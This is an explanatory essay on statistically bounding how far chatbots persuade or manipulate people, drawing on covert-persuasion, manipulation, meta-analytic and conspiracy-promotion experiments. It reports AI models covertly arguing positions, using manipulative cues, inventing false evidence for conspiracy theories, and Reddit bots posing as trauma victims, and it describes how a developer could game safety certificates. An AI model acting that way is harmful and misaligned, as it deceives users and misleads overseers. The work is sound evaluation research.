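| Share who raised the topic | Implied effect on them (SD) | Upper bound from dividing the overall bound | Upper bound from comparing only people who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.57 |

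A developer can use the effect of assignment to show that a chatbot has little influence on its users as a whole, because that effect already reflects how often the topic comes up. But the developer needs the effect on people who encountered the chatbot's covert arguments to show that those arguments are weak.

A claim about users as a whole can also become outdated when their topics change. They may well ask more about policies just before an election. If the share who raised the topic rose from 10% to 40% and the effect on each of them stayed the same, the average effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.14 SD. A developer that relied on the effect of assignment would have to keep monitoring what users discuss.

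### Whether laboratory effects carry over to ordinary use

Kalla's conclusion depends partly on the assumption that people seldom have openly persuasive conversations with chatbots unless researchers arrange them. The experiment did not test this assumption. The researchers arranged such a conversation for everyone in the third group, so evidence about how often these conversations otherwise happen has to come from other sources.

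In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if every response had led to a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, which shifted views by 21 points, the campaign would have changed the views of fewer than four in every thousand people it texted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns used such texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

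Simon considers persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still. Survey researchers get attention by paying participants, most of whom would not otherwise spend several minutes debating policy with a chatbot. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the researchers assigned people to talk with a chatbot about immigration or the minimum wage. The survey moved them on automatically after 500 seconds, and the researchers measured their attitudes immediately afterwards.

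Tadepalli goes further and argues that the persuasion seen in studies does not translate to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advert made with AI is not a conversation. Polling errors also have many causes, and a four-point error could easily hide a 1-point effect of AI in either direction. An election result with no comparison group, like an experiment that is too small, can't put a useful upper bound on the effect.

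Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda has a different limitation. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and they failed because they hardly reached anyone. A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience, as would anyone who secretly altered the assistant's instructions. Kalla's experiment is better evidence about the threat of covert persuasion through an assistant than the failures of campaigns and propagandists, because its participants were already using the chatbot.

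One field study found much stronger covert persuasion. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users can award a "delta" to someone who shifts their view. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. Linch reports that this placed them at about the 98th percentile of users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the same underlying model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile for similar arguments.

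The Reddit accounts argued openly but hid that they were AI, whereas people using Kalla's covert chatbot knew it was a chatbot but not that it was arguing for a position. The Zurich researchers could also choose discussions where someone had already stated an opinion, so their accounts did not depend on a topic coming up by chance. Deltas can't show what would have happened without the AI, because some of these users might have changed their minds after reading other people's comments.

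Hiding the AI's identity probably did not explain its success. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, one version of the chatbot claimed to be human and another said it was an AI. Their immediate effects differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale (standard error 0.033), so the 90% interval rules out a difference of more than about 15% of the chatbots' overall effect.

The Reddit accounts also had the advantage of being able to lie about their experiences. Linch notes that one posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, examined the accounts' persuasive tactics after the experiment ended early. Linch calls the experiment unethical but more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will probably lie too. Ethical rules normally prevent researchers from testing such deception, so laboratory experiments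 could understate what a deceptive system can do even if they overstate how much attention it would get.

Laboratory tasks can also be too easy for reasons unrelated to attention. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems raised more money than professional canvassers, but Linch points out that the donations were fractions of a pound and that people may behave differently when more money is at stake.

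Kalla's reading seems right for a chatbot that argues only when its users raise a subject. Survey experiments poorly estimate how much that chatbot would persuade the average user. They are more relevant to people who seek out political conversations and to systems that can start them.

### How far the small effect extends

The experiment tested a single economic policy and one covert strategy. People may bring up health, immigration or a particular candidate more often than that policy, and they may hold weaker views on some of these subjects. A covert chatbot could also bring up the policy unprompted or mention news selectively. An upper bound for one strategy does not apply to a more persuasive one, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could choose to test a weak strategy.

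Eight weeks is long for a persuasion experiment, but someone might use the same assistant for years. If the effect kept growing at the same rate and never faded, it would reach about 0.22 SD after a year. If about 40% of an effect survived each month, as in the 2025 experiments, it would level off at roughly 0.04 SD. Both figures are based on an estimate that may be mostly chance, but they show how much a claim about long-term use depends on whether small effects accumulate.

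Even a 1-point shift could matter if enough people use the chatbot. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum on the policy, 20% of them use a covert chatbot that favours one side, and half of those users (100,000 people) initially oppose that side. If 1% of these opponents switch, the gap in the vote moves by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the limit in the earlier election example.

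Kalla's chatbot would not have had this effect on a referendum, because it argued against each participant's view, and the resulting shifts in opposite directions would largely cancel out. A chatbot that pushed everyone the same way could plausibly have a similar effect on people who disagreed with it, but it might also make people who already agreed with it more likely to vote. If its effect were at the upper bound of 4.6 points and turnout did not change, it would move the gap by about 0.9 points.

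## When the average hides the differences: nine studies in three countries and a meta-analysis

Kalla tested one chatbot on one economic policy. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published a broader set of nine studies with 10,101 people, expanding on Google DeepMind's 610-person evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. They ran one study for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The results varied so much between domains that an overall average would be a poor guide to any of them.

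In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements. About a third of the people in each domain talked to a chatbot with instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to one with the same goal but no such instructions, and the rest read flip cards that favoured one side. The researchers measured four outcomes:

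- **Strengthened belief:** someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale.
- **Changed sides:** someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.
- **Commitment in principle:** someone agreed to sign a petition or consult an adviser.
- **Commitment of money:** someone gave up or risked part of a bonus.

### How a strong comparator can produce a null result

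The odds ratios for belief were largest in finance and smallest in health. The table shows strengthened belief for the chatbot instructed to manipulate.

| Domain | Strengthened after cards | Strengthened after chatbot | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 16.8% | 49.1% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Public policy | 46.8% | 56.2% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Health | 57.7% | 58.7% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |

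The share of people whose belief strengthened after talking to the chatbot was highest in health. Yet judged by the odds ratios, the chatbot had a large effect in finance and no detectable effect in health. The health result is null because the health cards also worked very well.

The finance odds ratio would have been 0.71 instead of 4.76 if the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, and the health odds ratio would have been about 7 if the health cards had been as weak as the finance cards. The tasks differ too much to swap the cards in practice, but the calculation shows how much an odds ratio depends on the comparator.

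Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they looked like reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. The chatbot also seems to have been worse at discussing health. Participants rated the version without manipulative instructions 2.8 out of 5 for its knowledge of health, compared with 4.3 for public policy, and they found it more repetitive on health.

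The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every participant received one-sided material. A group that received none would have shown how many people strengthen their beliefs anyway when they answer twice. The researchers could then have estimated the full effect of both the cards and the chatbot.

The right comparison depends on the claim. To support a claim that a chatbot has little influence, a developer needs to compare it with no message or a neutral conversation. A comparison with human persuaders shows what might change if AI replaced them.

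For the chatbot with manipulative instructions, the upper bound on its advantage over the health cards is about 6 percentage points. This bound applies only to that advantage, not to the chatbot's total influence.

The version without manipulative instructions did significantly worse than the health cards, with an odds ratio of 0.73 and an upper bound of 0.89, so it would pass an assurance test against the cards with any margin of 1 or more. Yet half of the people who were neutral or already leaned towards the supplement it favoured came to prefer that supplement much more strongly.

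A developer that wants a null result therefore has a reason to write excellent cards. Finalizing the cards before the experiment does not remove this incentive, but adding a group that receives no message exposes the problem. If the groups are equal in size, adding a third to a two-group experiment increases the total sample by 50%.

### Why a bound on outcomes does not certify the process

Instructions to manipulate raised the share of policy replies with a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the two versions of the chatbot differed significantly on only three of the 12 combinations of domain and outcome: strengthened belief in finance and both belief outcomes in health.

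The nine null results don't show that manipulative techniques are ineffective. On public policy, about 49% of people changed sides after talking to the version with manipulative instructions, compared with 46% for the version without them. The upper bound on the difference is between 8 and 9 percentage points, so the instructions may have made the AI considerably more persuasive.

Even a much tighter bound on how much an AI system persuades people would not show that it avoids manipulating them. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is a harm in itself because it undermines a person's ability to decide, whether or not it changes the decision. For example, a seller who lies to a customer has done something wrong even if the customer buys nothing.

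Attempts are also worth studying because a technique that fails on paid participants may work on someone who is lonely or frightened. The researchers found that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, and casting doubt on other sources of information with more. These correlations can't show which techniques work, since a chatbot may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

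A developer can put a separate upper bound on attempts that can often be tighter than the bound on outcomes. The 1,192 people who discussed policy with the version that had no manipulative instructions each received at least five replies, or about 6,000 in total. The upper bound on that version's 8.8% cue rate is about 9.4% if replies are independent, and about 10.2% if replies in the same conversation tend to be alike.

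This calculation leaves out errors by the language model that looked for the cues. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. It searched for only eight techniques, such as false urgency and pressure to conform, so a chatbot that misled people by leaving out inconvenient facts could score well.

The cue rate also depends on who is using the chatbot. When a language model played the participant, the rates rose to 64.5% with manipulative instructions and 22.3% without them. When the chatbot only had to help the simulated person decide, 1.9% of its replies still contained a cue. A claim about process therefore has to include the instructions, the users and the definition of a cue, just as a claim about outcomes has to include the comparator.

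### Passing every test separately

A developer who wants to certify that a chatbot's effect is below the margin in every domain and on every outcome needs an intersection–union test, which the chatbot passes only if it passes a separate test for each effect. Testing the average effect isn't enough, because small effects in health could mask a large one in finance.

Let δᵢ be the true effect in test i and Δᵢ its margin. The hypotheses are:

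- Null hypothesis: δᵢ ≥ Δᵢ for at least one i
- Alternative hypothesis: δᵢ < Δᵢ for every i

Each test can use the full 5% error rate, as in TOST. If the null hypothesis is true, at least one effect reaches its margin. The chatbot can then pass overall only if it passes the test for that effect, which happens at most 5% of the time.

If only one of several tests has to succeed, however, each test needs a stricter error rate. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, distinguish this union–intersection test from the similarly named intersection–union test.

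A developer could slip from one situation into the other by running 12 tests and publishing certificates only for the domains and outcomes that passed, just as it could release whichever version of a model passed. It can avoid this by naming the domains and outcomes in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

The table shows the test results for Gemini 3 Pro without manipulative instructions. Each odds ratio compares the model with the cards and is followed by its one-sided 95% upper bound, calculated from the published counts.

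| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.39 (1.67) | 3.53 (4.42) | 0.73 (0.89) |
| Changed sides | 1.83 (2.26) | 3.05 (3.81) | 0.79 (0.98) |
| Commitment in principle | 1.25 (1.44) | 1.16 (1.40) | 1.05 (1.25) |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 (1.52) | 1.38 (1.59) | 1.02 (1.30) |

With a margin of 1.5, the chatbot passes only six of the 12 tests, including all four in health, so it fails overall. To pass overall, it would need a margin of at least 4.42, the largest upper bound in the table. A developer could honestly certify the health results alone if it had planned to, but it would have to state on the certificate that the comparison was with persuasive cards.

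Akbulut and colleagues were looking for effects, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. For policy donations, the version with manipulative instructions had an odds ratio of 1.25. The p-value was about 0.06 before adjustment and 0.116 after, so the adjustment made this null result look more secure than it was.

### What it costs to pass every test

A harmless chatbot can easily fail when it has to pass every test, as in the earlier example with three outcomes. An FDA fact sheet describes the same trade-off in drug trials. Requiring a drug to succeed on several outcomes makes false claims rarer, but trials may miss real benefits more often.

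If a chatbot has a 90% chance of passing each of 12 independent tests, it has only a 28% chance of passing them all (0.9¹²). Testing the three countries separately makes 36 tests, and the chance of passing them all falls to about 2%. For a 90% chance of passing them all, each test needs 99.1% power with 12 tests and 99.7% with 36. By the earlier sample-size formula, that requires about 1.9 and 2.3 times as many people per test, respectively.

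Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome with a share near 50%. One test with 90% power needs about 1,710 people per group, and 36 tests need about 3,900 per group in every domain and country. Nine studies with two groups each would take about 70,000 people. But each belief outcome covers only about half of the participants, because it depends on their initial belief, so the total is closer to 140,000.

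The true number would be somewhat lower, because the tests aren't fully independent. Someone willing to sign a petition is probably more willing to donate, so a study that passes on one outcome is more likely to pass on the other. Hierarchical models, which use data from all the groups to estimate each group's effect, can reduce the number further if their assumptions hold.

Relaxing each test instead would make it too easy for a chatbot to pass when only one of its effects is small. If two independent tests each have a 22% error rate, a chatbot with both effects at the margin has only a 5% chance of passing both. But if one effect is at the margin and the other is close to zero, the chatbot would pass both about 22% of the time in a large experiment.

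A developer could also save money by testing in one country and assuming that the results hold in others. In the nine studies, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these comparisons combined people who talked to the chatbots with people who read the cards. They show that people in India answered or acted differently overall, which could be true even if the chatbot's effect was the same in all three countries.

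Testing whether the effect differs between countries requires comparing the odds ratios themselves. With a third of the sample in each country, the odds ratios for strengthened policy beliefs in two countries would have to differ by a factor of about 1.7 for the difference to be statistically significant. A non-significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that a certificate from one country applies in another.

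### When shifts in opposite directions cancel

Averages are most misleading when some effects are positive and others are negative. In the health studies, 46.3% of the people who read opposing cards changed sides, compared with 55.1% of those who used a chatbot with manipulative instructions and 40.7% of those who used one without them. The odds ratios relative to the cards were 1.42 and 0.79.

Combining the two chatbots gives 48.0% and an odds ratio of 1.07, with a 90% interval from 0.89 to 1.28. With limits of 0.77 and 1.3, the combined result would pass an equivalence test. The version with manipulative instructions would fail because its upper bound is 1.75. A developer that combined ordinary use with deliberate misuse could certify a chatbot that becomes more persuasive when someone asks it to manipulate.

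The same can happen between people. If a chatbot moves younger participants 8 points towards a policy and older participants 8 points away from it, and the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero. A bigger experiment would only narrow the interval around zero.

Researchers who plan to look at age would need about 200 people in each age group, with and without the chatbot, to have a 90% chance of detecting the shift, assuming a standard deviation of 27 points. If they didn't know which trait matters, they could check whether the chatbot makes final ratings more spread out. But the standard deviation would rise only from 27 to about 28.2, and detecting that would take nearly 5,000 people per group.

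Researchers can sometimes solve this problem by defining the outcome relative to the chatbot's goal, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Some of their chatbots argued for a policy and others against it, and this definition made successes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

Their yes-or-no outcomes can hide shifts in another way. Someone who moves from 10 to 45 on the 100-point scale after talking to a chatbot that supports the policy counts as unaffected because they have not changed sides. A developer should therefore also report the average shift in points.

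### The average of many studies and the next one

Researchers often combine experiments in a meta-analysis, which gives a weighted average of their results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 SD in favour of AI (p = 0.53).

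Readers can calculate an approximate 95% interval from the estimate (0.02) and its p-value (0.53). A p-value of 0.53 means that the estimate is about 0.63 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.02 / 0.63, or 0.032. The interval is then 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.032, or about −0.04 to 0.08. The published interval is slightly wider, at −0.048 to 0.093, because 0.02 is rounded.

The published interval lies within ±0.1 SD, so the average would pass an equivalence test with that margin. But the meta-analysis reports an I² of 76%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The average therefore does not show that AI and human persuaders are always about equally effective.

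A prediction interval takes these differences into account. It estimates where the effect in a new comparison of a similar kind would fall, whereas a confidence interval estimates the average of all such effects. With k results, an average of g and a standard error of SE, the formulas are:

- 95% confidence interval: g ± 1.96 × SE
- 95% prediction interval: g ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For 12 results, t is 2.23.

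Hölbling and colleagues do not give a prediction interval, but we can estimate one from their other figures. Let s² be the squared standard error of a typical study, estimated from the numbers of participants as about 0.0031. Since I² = τ² / (τ² + s²), τ² is about 0.0098 and τ is about 0.10. The published confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.036 for the pooled effect. The prediction interval is therefore 0.02 ± 2.23 × √(0.0098 + 0.0013), or about −0.21 to 0.26.

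The prediction interval is more than three times as wide as the confidence interval. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 27, the confidence interval puts the average difference between about −1 and 2.5 points, but the difference in the next comparison could plausibly be anything from a 6-point advantage for humans to a 7-point advantage for AI. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, there is about a one in four chance that AI's advantage in that comparison would exceed 0.1 SD.

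More studies of the same kind would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval would stay at roughly ±0.2 SD around the average because it reflects real variation between studies. A developer that wants to rely on published research for a new system should therefore compare the equivalence margin with the prediction interval.

Twelve results are too few to tell what causes the variation. The difference between single messages and conversations was −0.05 SD when analyzed alone, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.10, but −0.49 when the researchers added the type of model and the subject to the analysis. They warn that this larger analysis may fit noise, and it also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models.

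### Why equal to humans does not mean harmless

A chatbot that matches a human persuader may still change many minds, as one did in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues. Their experiments, which used a video or a campaign advert as the human persuader, supplied almost half of the participants in the meta-analysis.

A chatbot can also have far more conversations than a person can. If it is as persuasive as a person in each conversation, it could therefore have much more influence overall, so a certificate based on a human comparator would need a separate limit on how much the chatbot is used.

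An older meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), also found AI as persuasive as humans overall. Its large sample, 53,977 participants across 121 experiments, makes the average more precise, but it could not include language models released after it was published.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

The 2025 meta-analysis covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its search for studies ended in May 2025. The experiments with debaters and canvassers mentioned earlier came a year later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported 18,978 conversations in which newer systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, competed with people. AI was more persuasive than every group in the table. The table gives effects on attitudes in points on a 0–100 scale.

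| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

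The debaters included four world champions, and they were paid to research the issues and given cash prizes for doing well. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations. In the charity experiment, where people could donate some of a £1 bonus, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

If the standard deviation is about 27 points, AI's lead was 0.17 SD over the uncoached debaters and 0.22 SD over the canvassers. Both leads are well above the top of the meta-analysis's confidence interval, 0.093, but within its prediction interval, which extends to 0.26. The average alone would have been a poor forecast of these results. AI's lead over ordinary online workers, 0.30 SD, was slightly above even the prediction interval.

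Newer models account for only part of the difference between the two sets of results. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. They also told the models to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

One of their experiments shows how much a finding of no difference depends on such conditions. They limited some of the AI systems to the debaters' pace, with about 50 words per message and a delay of about 90 seconds. These systems and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This result is precise enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points.

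In the same experiment, the AI systems without these limits beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The limits reduced the checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12, which probably explains much of the change. A developer that tested its chatbot only with short, slow replies would get a valid result for that version, but the result would not apply once the developer removed the limits.

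Even the slowed-down systems persuaded people. The coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points compared with a neutral chat, so an AI that matched them had about the same effect.

AI's lead over the human persuaders also varied with people's initial support for the policy. It was 8.7 points among those with fairly low support (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with fairly high support (the 75th). Part of this gap may exist because supporters have less room to increase their support. A developer that set a 5-point margin for AI's advantage could come close to passing the test if it recruited mostly supporters, but would clearly fail if it recruited mostly opponents.

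The measured effect also depends on when attitudes are measured. When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the effect of human persuaders was 0.4 points (interval −1.1 to 1.9) and no longer significant. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. A study that measured attitudes only then would have needed a very large sample to find either effect, and a null result from a smaller study would not have shown that the original conversations had little influence.

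## A model that refuses: putting a bound on rare failures

The chatbots in most of these experiments did what researchers asked, but a model with working safeguards refuses many requests to mislead people. Its average effect may therefore be small even if it does real damage the few times it complies. A developer needs to bound how often such damage happens, as well as the average effect.

### Experiments in promoting conspiracy theories

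*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to either promote or debunk the theory. In three of the four experiments, the chatbot was also allowed to invent evidence.

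The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when debunking one. In the second experiment, the standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Its safeguards made little difference because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them.

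The two effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment. In the first, promotion was 1.5 points stronger, with a 95% interval from −0.95 to 4.01. That result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of about 3.6 points, and the second experiment's result would pass with a margin of about 3.2. So truth had at most a small advantage over falsehood in changing the average person's mind.

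In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6. The fourth experiment tested four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (95% interval) | Conversations in which it tried | Supporting claims that were false |
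|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | 21% | 3.6% |

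GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. It declined outright in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in another 62.5%, so people believed it less afterward.

An accuracy rule is a weaker safeguard than refusal. When GPT-4o followed the rule and still argued for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It picked suggestive facts and left out their context. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss this.

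### How an average hides the failures

If a model complies in a share π of conversations, its average effect is:

average effect = π × (effect when it complies) + (1 − π) × (effect when it does not)

In the third experiment, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. Belief rose by 4.6 points on average overall, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other conversations. The overall average therefore understates the rise among people the model tried to mislead.

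The gap could be much wider for GPT-5.2. The upper bound on its average effect is about −11 points, so it would pass a one-sided assurance test even with a margin of zero. But it tried to promote the theory to a few dozen people. If it raised their belief by 20 points, about as much as Claude and Grok did, and everyone else's belief fell by 23, the average would still be −14.

The same thing happened with a second outcome. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. GPT-5.2 cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 20.8 percentage points, while Claude raised it by 8.8 points (p = 0.057) and Grok by 8.5 (p = 0.061). Neither increase is significant, but the p-values imply upper bounds of about 16 points. Costello and colleagues write in their abstract that promotion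 "had little effect" on these posts, but that describes four models together.

A model with better safeguards might fail far less often than GPT-5.2 did. Suppose its refusals leave people's beliefs unchanged, but 1 person in 1,000 moves 50 points. A shift of that size is realistic for a single failure, since one participant in the second experiment rated a theory about the government spreading chemtrails at 49 before talking to GPT-4o and at 99 afterwards.

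The average effect of this hypothetical model is 0.05 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a margin that small is 0.002 SD, so the earlier sample-size formula gives 17.1 / 0.002², or about 4.3 million people per group. A test with a more practical margin of 2 points would miss the problem, because even if the model moved 1 person in 30 by 50 points, its average effect would be only 1.7 points.

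### The rule of three

Bounding the rate of large shifts directly requires far fewer people. The tester defines an event, such as a rise of at least 40 points in someone's belief in a false theory, and counts the participants who experience it. In the first experiment, a rise that large occurred in 7% of the people GPT-4o tried to convince.

Suppose each of n people independently has a probability p of an event. The chance that none of them has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

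- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00
- p ≈ 3 / n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 20 people, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%, and the difference is negligible in larger samples.

Doctors use the rule to judge claims that a procedure has never gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series and 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

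Finding no failures can be uninformative even when the bound sounds low. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The upper bound on the reaction rate is 1.8%, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

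To rule out the rate of 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example, a tester needs about 3,000 people without an event, while the test of the average needs more than 4 million people per group. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people without an event. Even that bound may be too lax for a popular product. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) wrote *Who's in Charge?*, and 1 in 10,000 of them is more than 80,000 people.

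Requiring a completely clean result is also hard on good models. A model that causes an event in 1 person in 50,000 is five times safer than the limit, but it would have a 45% chance of at least one event among 30,000 people. A tester can plan for a few events by recruiting more participants. If k events occur, the exact binomial bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%:

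Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. The table gives the results for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

| Events allowed | Upper bound if that many occur | People needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 | 87% |
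| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 | 98% |

The tester has to choose a row before the study begins. Someone who planned for no events, saw one and then recruited another 17,000 people would give the model a second chance to pass.

### When the event also happens without the AI

These calculations assume that the model caused every event. But people can move 40 points on a slider because they were careless the first time or misread the question. The conspiracy experiments can't show how often this happens, because every participant talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them. The researchers left out a control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who discussed something else. But that finding concerns the average change, which can be close to zero even when some people shift a lot in opposite directions.

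The problem is worse for severe harms such as a mental health crisis or a ruinous investment. Among 30,000 people followed for several months, some would suffer such a harm even without using a chatbot, so a study of them cannot have zero cases.

Drug safety researchers have the same difficulty. Qizilbash, Kataria and colleagues (2023), in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, studied whether an inhaled painkiller damages the liver. They planned for 1,250 patients, and by the rule of three, finding no cases of liver damage would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 of these patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group that received other painkillers.

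Doctors confirmed liver problems in 20 of 1,236 patients who took the drug and 23 of 1,101 who did not. Although the rate was lower with the drug, the upper bound on any increase is about 4.5 per 1,000, nearly twice what it would have been with no cases. But the confirmed rate with the drug, 1.6%, was significantly higher than the 0.6% found in hospital records of 45,112 earlier patients with fractures. Those records may have missed cases that the study's doctors looked for.

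A study needs many more participants if the event it measures also happens without the AI. If the event happens to 1 person in 1,000 without the AI, ruling out an additional 1 in 10,000 with 90% power takes about 1.7 million people per group. If it happens to 1 in 100, the same test takes about 17 million per group.

A tester can avoid most of this problem by choosing an event that rarely happens without the AI. For example, an event might count only if someone's belief rose by 40 points and the transcript shows the model arguing for the false theory. Reviewers who don't know which chatbot a person used could make that judgement, much as a blinded committee confirmed the liver problems. This works less well for a crisis that develops over months, because the chatbot's part may not be obvious from any one conversation.

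### Why testers cannot wait for severe harm

If a model harms 1 person in 10,000, a test with 30,000 people will harm three of them on average. Researchers can make that acceptable when the harm is a temporary change of belief. Costello and colleagues warned participants beforehand that the information might be inaccurate. Afterward, they told everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory that it might have lied, and had another AI correct the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The researchers also asked for mock posts because they did not want anyone to spread a conspiracy theory in public.

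Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could talk people into assault or suicide, because no debriefing can undo either one. They have to rely on milder outcomes, such as shifts in belief about chemtrails. A bound on those shifts is some evidence about more dangerous persuasion, but the rates could be quite different.

Ethics rules also tend to exclude the people most at risk from studies. In Sharma and colleagues' study, a language model rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. If the same share applied to participants, a study of 30,000 would include about 100 such people. Observing no failures would show only that the failure rate among them was below about 3%, and a study that excluded them would provide no evidence about their rate.

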